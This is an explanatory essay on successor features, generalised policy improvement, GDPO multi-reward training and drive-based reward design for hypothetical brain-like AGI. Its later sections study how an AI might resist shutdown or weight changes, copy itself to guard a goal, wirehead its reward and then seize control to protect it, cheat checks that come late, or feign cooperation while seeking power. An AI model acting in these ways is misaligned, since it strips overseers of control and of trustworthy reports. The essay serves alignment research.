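Suppose a rat enters a maze at a fork. The left passage leads straight to one sip of water. The right passage leads to a second fork, where one arm has two pellets and the other has three sips of water. The trial ends when the rat has eaten or drunk what it finds. It trains with a weight of 10 for a pellet and 6 for a sip, and γ is 0.9.

At the second fork, the pellets are worth 20 and the water 18, so the rat learns to go for the pellets. From the entrance, it therefore predicts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units of food and no water if it turns right, and one unit of water if it turns left. With the training weights, right is worth 18 and left is worth 6. After a large meal, the food weight is 0, so right is worth 0 and left is still worth 6. The rat turns left on its next trial without more learning, whereas a rat with one cached value for each turn would still go right.

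Turning left is better than walking to unwanted pellets, but it is a mistake because the three sips beyond the second fork are worth 0.9 × 3 × 6 = 16.2. As in the reward bases model, the stored prediction is based on the rat's past behavior, which was to go on to the pellets. The rat may know what each arm contains from trying both early in training, and it would choose the water if the experimenter put it down at the second fork. But it has little chance to correct the prediction, because it now turns left unless it explores, so it rarely reaches the second fork.

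Barreto and colleagues' repair is to store successor features for several policies. Suppose the rat has also trained on days when it was thirsty but not hungry, so it has a second policy that goes to the water:

| First turn | Policy after that | Food | Water | Value before the meal | Value after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Either | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Go to the pellets | 1.8 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
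| Right | Go to the water | 0 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

At each step, the rat uses its current weights to value every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_a\,\max_j\,\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

This is generalised policy improvement. After the meal, the highest entry is 16.2, so the rat turns right. At the second fork, it repeats the calculation and chooses the water.

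### What the theorems promise

Barreto and colleagues prove that in every state the new policy does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from a shortfall caused by errors in the stored values. With γ at 0.9, the shortfall can be as much as 20 times the largest error.

They also prove a limit on how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit grows with the difference between the current weights and the nearest set for which the agent has learned the best policy, since an agent should do well if it has already learned the best policy for similar weights. But the limit can be so loose that it is almost useless. If the rat had only the pellet policy, the meal would have changed its weights by 10, and the most of any feature it can get in one step is 3, so the theorem would allow a loss of 20 × 3 × 10 = 600. The rat would actually lose 10.2, because it would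 get 6 instead of 16.2. The theorem also treats the weights as fixed for the whole task, but hunger and thirst change as an animal eats, drinks and waits.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards aren't a weighted sum of the stored features. This matters if an animal comes to need something it hasn't been tracking.

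Even with several policies, an agent can miss the best route. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that walks to work past two cafés, one with better coffee and the other with better food. When it wants both, it should visit both. It can switch between stored policies on the way, and so follow a route that no single policy contains in full. But it will never go from the first café to the second unless one of its policies already connects them.

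### Tests with changing rewards

In the 2016 paper, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones on its way to a goal. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, and each change began a new task, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward on average as one that reused old policies in another way, which collected about twice as much as an ordinary learner. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

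In a second test, which used a simulated robot arm, the agent trained on four of 12 targets. As it trained on one target, it got better at reaching all the others, including the eight it never practised.

The 2020 work is closer to the salt experiment. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid learned one policy for collecting coffee and another for collecting food. When the researchers gave food a negative weight, the agent immediately began to collect coffee and avoid food, though it had never practised avoiding anything. An ordinary learner started far behind but eventually overtook it, so the agent's immediate solution was good but not the best. Food went from attractive to repulsive, the reverse of the salt lever's change, and the researchers supplied the new weight themselves.

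An agent can also learn the weights by comparing the rewards it receives with the features that came with them, as the agent in the four rooms did. It would then need to taste a food in a new bodily state before it could adjust, but one taste could change the value of every route to that food. Unlike reward bases, this could explain incentive learning in Balleine's rats, as long as the agent remembered separate weights for each bodily state.

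But salt-deprived rats didn't need such a taste, so their bodies must have supplied the weight for salt in some other way. The idea also doesn't explain why Balleine's rats needed the experience for the lever but not for the flap in front of the food.

### Changed rewards and changed paths in people

A successor representation should handle some changes well and others badly, so researchers can test whether people use one. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a test. Participants first learn two sequences, say A, B, C followed by a large reward and D, E, F followed by a small one. In a second phase, the sequences start at B and E, so participants don't see A or D. In one condition, the rewards swap, so C now leads to the small reward and F to the large one. In the other, the last steps swap, so B leads to F and E leads to C, but C and F keep their rewards. Participants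 then choose between A and D.

D is now the better choice in both conditions. A person who has stored "A leads to C" and "C is worth a lot" can update the second fact when the rewards change and switch to D. When the path changes instead, they still expect C after A because they haven't seen A since the change.

| What the person has stored | Switches to D after the rewards change? | Switches to D after the path changes? |
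|---|---|---|
| One cached value for A and one for D | No | No |
| Which later steps follow A and D | Yes | No |
| Each single step, for planning | Yes | Yes |

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, as a successor representation predicts. The researchers call this "semi-flexible choice" and suggest that some habits may consist of outdated predictions about what follows what.

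*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites the same work as evidence that people also have trouble when their own policy needs to change, as the rat does at the first fork.

The result doesn't completely rule out planning, since a planner who found it harder to learn a new sequence than a new reward would also do worse when the path changed. But cached values alone can't explain the result, because they would fail in both conditions. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that temporal-difference learning can produce choices that look like planning if the brain gives it predictions of future states.

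How people learn such predictions is less clear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* says that researchers have often assumed people use the temporal-difference rule, but it treats the question as open. In a brain, that rule would need a separate error for each prediction, so the doubts about dopamine that apply to reward bases apply here too.

### A robot with thousands of predictions

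Successor features all belong to one policy and one discount factor. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, had already proposed something broader, called a general value function. It predicts the total of any signal x until some stopping point T, plus a final amount z:

$$q(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T} x_k + z_T\Big]$$

The designer chooses the signal, the final amount, the rule for stopping and the policy to assume. An ordinary value function is the special case in which the signal is the agent's real reward. A game player could also predict how many moves are left, using a signal of 1 for each move and a final amount of 0.

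The Horde system learns many of these predictions in parallel. Sutton and colleagues call each learner a demon. Some demons predict what would happen under a given policy, while others learn a policy that maximizes their signal. The researchers tested Horde on a small wheeled robot and found that a laptop could run thousands of demons in real time.

One demon learned to predict how long it would be before the robot hit an obstacle. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet, then adjusted its predictions when the researchers held the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor. In a third experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned to do nearly as well as possible. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps,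 so learning eight policies took only four times as long as learning one.

The eight demons learned useful policies from behaviour that followed none of those policies. A rat in the maze could similarly improve its route to the water on days when it mostly goes for food, as long as it sometimes tries the water arm. It wouldn't need separate thirsty days to learn this second policy.

General value functions are more flexible than successor features, but their predictions can't always be added together. If one function predicts food under the best policy for getting food, and another predicts water under the best policy for getting water, the sum can be more than the rat could ever get, because it may not be able to follow both policies. Separate learners for each need can make the same mistake. Successor features avoid it because all the predictions in one set are based on the same policy,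 and generalised policy improvement picks the best set instead of adding sets together.

General value functions and successor features overlap. McGill University's *General Value Functions, General Policy Evaluation and General Policy Improvement* (2024) notes that the signal in a general value function can be a list of numbers. A full set of successor features is therefore a single general value function. Sutton and colleagues mostly left open how an agent should use its predictions to make decisions, and successor features offer one answer.

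### Adding rewards before a language model learns

Developers often train language models with several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

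*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose a model gives two answers, and each can earn two rewards, both scored 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the advantages are the same. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves more generally that once the program has added the rewards, it can't distinguish different ways of reaching the same total.

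Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation separately for each reward, and only then adds the results. In the two-answer example, an answer that earns both rewards now gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions. Before that step, an example with four answers looks like this:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage if added first (GRPO) | Advantage if added last (GDPO) |
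|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO favours the correct answer here only because correctness varied less than length within the group. If two answers had been correct and one short, it would have favoured the short one. GDPO therefore prevents a reward that varies a lot from dominating the total, a problem *Decomposer* (2026) also describes, but it does not account for which reward matters more.

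One of Liu and colleagues' examples also seems to be wrong. They consider three answers, two earning only the first reward and one earning only the second, so each totals 1. They say GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. The advantages calculated from each reward separately are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel when added.

In their experiments, GDPO usually did better, though not always. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, these were the results:

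| Model | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| After GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| After GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter, but only GRPO made them noticeably less accurate. With two larger models, both methods reduced accuracy on AIME, but GDPO reduced it less. On several other sets of problems, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

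Other teams soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information before answering, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train one that improves prompts for image generators.

But GDPO doesn't let a model revalue outcomes at once. It still combines the rewards into one advantage before each update. The trained model has no separate stored values for correctness and brevity that a developer could reweight, so the developer has to train it again to change the balance.

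Even then, changing the weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the share of overlong AIME answers barely changed. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model learned it almost regardless of the weight.

When the reward was changed so that brevity counted only if the answer was also correct, the GDPO model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but its share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. No fixed weights on the two original rewards could express this rule, because they would give a short answer the same bonus whether it was right or wrong.

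## What would drive-based reward mean for brain-like AGI?

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation would work on the same principles as the human brain's. Nobody has built one, so most claims about its motives are arguments, backed by a few simulations and some tests on language models. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and an innate part that steers the learning, partly by issuing rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division. Its writer proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training goals into the brain. Programmers would have to design the steering part of an AGI. They could give the AGI one reward or several, and could make some of its drives ease once satisfied, as hunger does.

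### Seeing one motive and removing it

In 2021, Byrnes proposed splitting an AGI's reward into parts that mean different things to its programmers, such as one for following yesterday's instruction and another for following last week's. The AGI would learn a separate value for each part and add the values up to compare plans. It would use the total prediction error, as usual, to learn which plans to think of. Byrnes guessed that the extra values would add a few per cent to the computation needed, whereas a separate policy for each reward would multiply it several times.

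In his example of the problem, an alien deletes a person's desire for the respect of people they admire. The person now feels nothing when everyone laughs at their joke, and after a few such disappointments they stop telling jokes. But they might go on watching football for months, because they never realised that they had become a fan to fit in with their friends. The change has to pass back through many steps before it affects their interest in football.

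Suppose an AGI values watching football at 7 for approval and 2 for enjoyment, and reading at 0 and 5. Football wins by 9 to 5. If a programmer sets the weight on approval to 0, reading immediately wins by 5 to 2. The programmer could also have seen beforehand that football appealed mainly because of approval, even without knowing what football was. After the change, the idea of watching football would still come to mind, and the AGI might sometimes act on it out of habit, but it would find the plan unappealing whenever it considered doing so.

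One commenter objected that an agent that plans wouldn't need any of this, because it would look ahead, see that approval was now worth nothing and change its behavior at once. That is true of an agent that predicts the results of every plan to the end. But many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for the rest, and that value would still include what approval used to be worth. Byrnes replied only that "model-based" covers too many different methods for the objection to establish much.

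Other commenters pointed out that similar methods already existed, including Horde and successor features. Byrnes welcomed this, and by August 2021 he had come to think that the brain does more or less what he had proposed. In his model, some brain areas generate a thought and others score it on dozens or hundreds of innate criteria, such as how much salt it would lead to. The hypothalamus and brainstem then weigh these scores according to the state of the body.

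The separate values show which drive a plan serves, but not how. An AGI that wanted its programmers' approval could do good work or hide its mistakes, and both plans would score highly for approval. Byrnes calls the method "ersatz interpretability" because the programmers learn only the answers to questions they chose in advance. The scores also have to be accurate for plans unlike any the AGI has tried, which he regards as an unsolved problem.

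Byrnes compares the weights to a car's steering wheel, which has to work immediately, but he accepts that an AGI with goals for the future would want to take the wheel itself, which could also make it difficult to remove a motive. In January 2026 he still thought the feature was valuable but wasn't sure what to do with it. The case for its safety still rests on argument. Simulations of reward bases and successor features show that new weights can change behaviour quickly, but the simulated agents had no way to interfere with the weights.

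### Would an agent stop when it had enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn about tides, invent tools and found a company. They present this as a way for intelligence to develop. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley compare the agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world to make paperclips.

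They recommend giving an agent separate rewards for safety, law and social norms alongside its main task. The agent could then explain, for example, that it took a slightly slower route because doing so halved the risk of hitting someone, and people could change the balance between the rewards without retraining it. Simulations provide some evidence for this approach. When Vamplew and colleagues trained agents to avoid side effects, finding a safe policy sometimes took much more tuning with a single reward than with separate ones. However, separate rewards generally need more computation, and researchers have studied them much less.

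A sceptical reader asked what the approach offered beyond the obvious effects of splitting a reward into channels. The main reply was that safety depends on many things, which are hard to express in one number and hard to change later. That is a good reason for designers to use several rewards, but it doesn't make an agent want less, because an agent can try to maximize five things as easily as one.

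Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, wants to limit the goals themselves. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* (2025), he points out that too much food or warmth harms an animal just as too little does. He suggests penalising an agent by the square of its distance from each target. If the target is 100 paperclips, making either 90 or 110 brings a penalty of 100, so the agent has no reason to make extra. Squaring also favours balance between targets. Being 5 short on one target brings a penalty of 25, while being 3 short on each of two brings a total penalty of 18.

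Pihlakas expects an agent that is close to all its targets to rest, because it has little left to gain. His *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* argues that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of unlimited goals, by contrast, has no natural stopping point.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tried a less strict approach, in which losses count for more than gains. They put the agent's predicted total for each goal through a curve before adding the results. Their most successful curve was

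$$f(x)=\ln(x+1)\ \text{ if } x>0,\qquad f(x)=1-e^{-x}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a fast plan scores 10 for the task and −3 for safety, while a careful plan scores 2 and 0:

| Plan | Plain sum | Curved sum | Curved sum if all scores are divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7 | −16.7 | 0.34 |
| Careful | 2 | 1.10 | 0.18 |

The curve makes the agent choose the careful plan only when the scores are in their original units. If the scores are a tenth as large, the curve is nearly straight and the agent goes back to the fast plan. So someone still has to decide how bad a given harm is. Smith and colleagues knew that scale could matter, so they repeated their experiments with either the task reward or the safety reward up to 100 times larger or smaller.

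They tested the curves in four small simulated worlds. In one, the agent carried bottles that might break if it dropped them. An agent with this curve learned faster than one that first secured a minimum level of safety and then pursued its task. The benefit comes from how the agent balances its goals. The agent still always gains from having more, because the logarithm keeps rising.

The predicted totals cover only future rewards, but Skalse and Abate point out that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already gained. To take that into account, the agent would also need a record of its past rewards.

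A single unlimited goal may be enough to override the limited ones. In another of Smith and colleagues' formulas, the reward is the task score minus the square of any safety violation. The agent will therefore accept any violation smaller than 100 if a plan adds 10,000 to the task score, and any violation smaller than 1,000 if it adds a million.

Pihlakas accepts that money and protection against future risks have no natural limit, and proposes diminishing returns for them. Many of the drives that Byrnes imagines for an AGI, such as curiosity, altruism and following norms, have no obvious target either. Programmers also wouldn't always want a drive to weaken once it is satisfied. A drive to avoid harming people, for example, shouldn't weaken because the AGI has harmed nobody recently. But Pihlakas warns that safety needs some limit too, or an agent might use all its resources to make sure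 it was safe.

### Language models with a target to hit

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can follow limited goals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did several simple text tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes moved it up and down. After each step, the model received its reward, which fell if the quantity went too high or too low.

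Both models usually did well with one quantity. With two, they often did well at first and then began adding far too much to one of them. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised the amount it added by 5 at almost every step. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target.

The runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this task don't quite fit their view that the models fall back on maximising one goal and neglect the other. Just before the last step of the same run, the other quantity was 6 below its target, and the model added exactly 6. In two other runs, GPT-4o mini also kept correcting one quantity sensibly while adding needlessly to the other. It may have been continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers, which is one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider. Hiding those answers from the model would help to test this.

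A different task gives clearer evidence of neglect. At each step, the models divided 10 units between two goals, each with rewards that shrank as the model collected more. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 on it gave all 10 to the same goal. An explicit reminder to balance the goals made such failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure happened, and both models are small ones from 2024, so newer models may do better. More importantly, the experimenters only described the limited rewards to the models, which other companies had already trained without such rewards. The results therefore suggest that describing a limit to a model doesn't reliably make it stop, but they can't show how an agent trained with drives that can be satisfied would behave. Researchers could test such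 agents in the simulated worlds from Pihlakas (2024), *From homeostasis to resource sharing*.

### Keeping a full store full

An agent with a limited goal may still take extreme steps to make sure that the goal is met. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay imagined a lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It could rent a server and run a copy of its own code with the laziness removed. The copy might build a fortress around the bin to raise the chance of keeping 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

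Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that limited goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He added that the copy ought to have several limited goals too, and so should stop building walls when other things mattered more. But this assumes that the first AI would want to build a moderate copy, which the commenter doubted.

Pihlakas's better reply is that someone who asks for 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away and use them, so the AI can finish the job and forget about it. However, this weakens the comparison with animals, because homeostasis means keeping something at the right level indefinitely. An animal always needs to eat again, so a drive modelled on hunger would give an AGI a lasting reason to protect its supplies.

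How much it would store depends on the risks and costs as well as on the drive. Suppose an agent needs one unit of energy a day, and running out during a shortage would cost it 1,000. It keeps adding to its store for as long as another day's supply reduces the expected loss by more than that supply costs:

| Chance that a shortage lasts more than n days | Store if a day's supply costs 1 | Store if a day's supply costs 0.001 |
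|---|---|---|
| 1/2<sup>n</sup> | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1/(n + 1) | 31 days | 999 days |

The agent needs the same amount each day in all four cases. If long shortages are very unlikely, it soon has enough, even when supplies are easy to get. If long shortages are more likely, it stores over 30 times as much when supplies are easier to get. A more capable agent would presumably get supplies more easily, so a drive that limits how much a weak agent stores might not limit a strong one.

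Pihlakas also expects agents with limited goals to accept being switched off more readily than maximisers would. Whether they do depends on how their reward is calculated. Suppose an agent is 5 units from its target and can get there in one step. If its reward is the reduction in distance, it loses a reward of 5 by being switched off first, so it has an incentive to resist. If it instead receives a penalty at every step for its distance from the target, and switching it off ends the penalties, it has no incentive to resist and might even have one to be switched off.

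### Planning for different motives

An AGI whose motives depend on its state could expect to want different things tomorrow. Suppose it isn't thirsty today but will be tomorrow, and its programmers plan to lower the weight it gives to finishing tasks overnight. What it does today depends on which weights it uses to judge tomorrow's outcomes:

| Weights it uses for tomorrow | Does it store water today? | Does it object to the programmers' change? | Could it gain by changing its own weights? |
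|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | No | Yes | No |
| Tomorrow's | Yes | No | Yes |

If the AGI judges tomorrow by today's weights, water seems worthless and tomorrow's unfinished tasks look like a loss to prevent. If it uses tomorrow's weights, it prepares for its thirst and loses nothing when the programmers make tasks matter less, but it could get an easy reward by giving itself a strong desire for something plentiful. At least in this simple argument, neither method is safe in every respect.

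Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be closer to the agent that uses today's weights, because it would judge a plan by how appealing the plan is to it now rather than by the reward it expects later. People don't fit either description neatly. Someone who has just had dinner may still buy food for tomorrow, perhaps because they have learned to like having a full cupboard.

### Changing the gauge instead of the world

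An agent could also tamper with its own reward, which AI researchers call wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Olds reported in 1958 that some rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without eating or resting, until they collapsed.

An agent with drives has more to tamper with, because it could alter its own hunger reading. Whether this increases its reward depends on how the reading is used to calculate reward. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry agent and 3 after it has eaten one. If reward is the amount of food multiplied by hunger, an agent that resets its reading to the hungry level before each pellet can get 10 every time.

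Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the reduction in distance from the set point, which removes the incentive for that trick. Raising the hunger reading by 5 gives a reward of −5 now, and eating at the next step gives +5, which is worth only 4.5 today with a discount factor of 0.9. But a hungry agent could still set the reading to "full" and get as much reward as it would from a meal. That reward is at least limited, since an agent that is 5 units short can gain only 5, whereas an agent that tampers with a pebble counter can keep raising the count.

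A small reward for tampering could still lead to serious harm. Byrnes argues that an AGI would expect people to find and repair the fault, so it might first try to take control of its surroundings or build another AI to guard it. Limiting the drive doesn't remove this danger, because the agent would want to keep the reading at "full" indefinitely.

Byrnes doesn't think that an AGI would necessarily want to tamper, though. He has never taken cocaine, and the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, although he knows it would produce intense feelings. In his model, what an agent finds appealing depends much more on what it has experienced than on what it has read. An AGI might similarly know that changing a reading would bring a large reward without wanting to do it. The rats with electrodes fit this model, because they had felt the stimulation before they became so keen on the lever.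 But an AGI that tampered with a reading by accident would then have experienced the reward too.

### Would a slower check catch cheating?

Animals check the taste of sugar against later signals from the gut. Programmers could do something similar by rewarding an AI when its code passes a quick test and adjusting the reward later if the code turns out not to work.

Delay weakens the check. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 10 immediately, and a check ten steps later always detects it and takes away 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, that penalty is worth only about 7 when the agent decides, so cheating still gains it about 3. The penalty would have to be more than about 29 to deter cheating, or about 57 if the check caught only half of it. If the agent could tell which half the check would miss, even an enormous penalty wouldn't stop it from cheating in those cases.

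In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes goes further and objects to a broad class of reward functions he calls "behaviorist", which he contrasts with those based on reading an AI's thoughts. He thinks the class includes almost every reward function in published work on reinforcement learning and language models, and that all of them would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to seize power. A slow check on the results of an AI's work seems to belong to this class, and it might equally teach the AI to be honest or to avoid getting caught.

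The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the AI is thinking. Byrnes's account of the salt experiment includes something like this, because the innate circuits respond as soon as the rat expects salt. In an AGI, a score for deception could make a dishonest plan unappealing before the AGI acted on it. But the AGI would have a reason to think about the plan in ways that the score didn't pick up. Byrnes describes the parts of the brain that produce thoughts and the parts that score them as partly working against each other, as when someone tries not to cry in front of their boss and fails.

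This argument is about systems nobody has built, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reward function that would work. His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for research into which reward functions, if any, would make an AGI care about people for their own sake, and suggests learning from biology. A commenter on it doubted that any single reward number could be safe if a very capable AI maximised it hard enough. The commenter listed separate objectives among the things designers could change, along with the AI's early training, the limits on what it can do and the tools for inspecting its thoughts.
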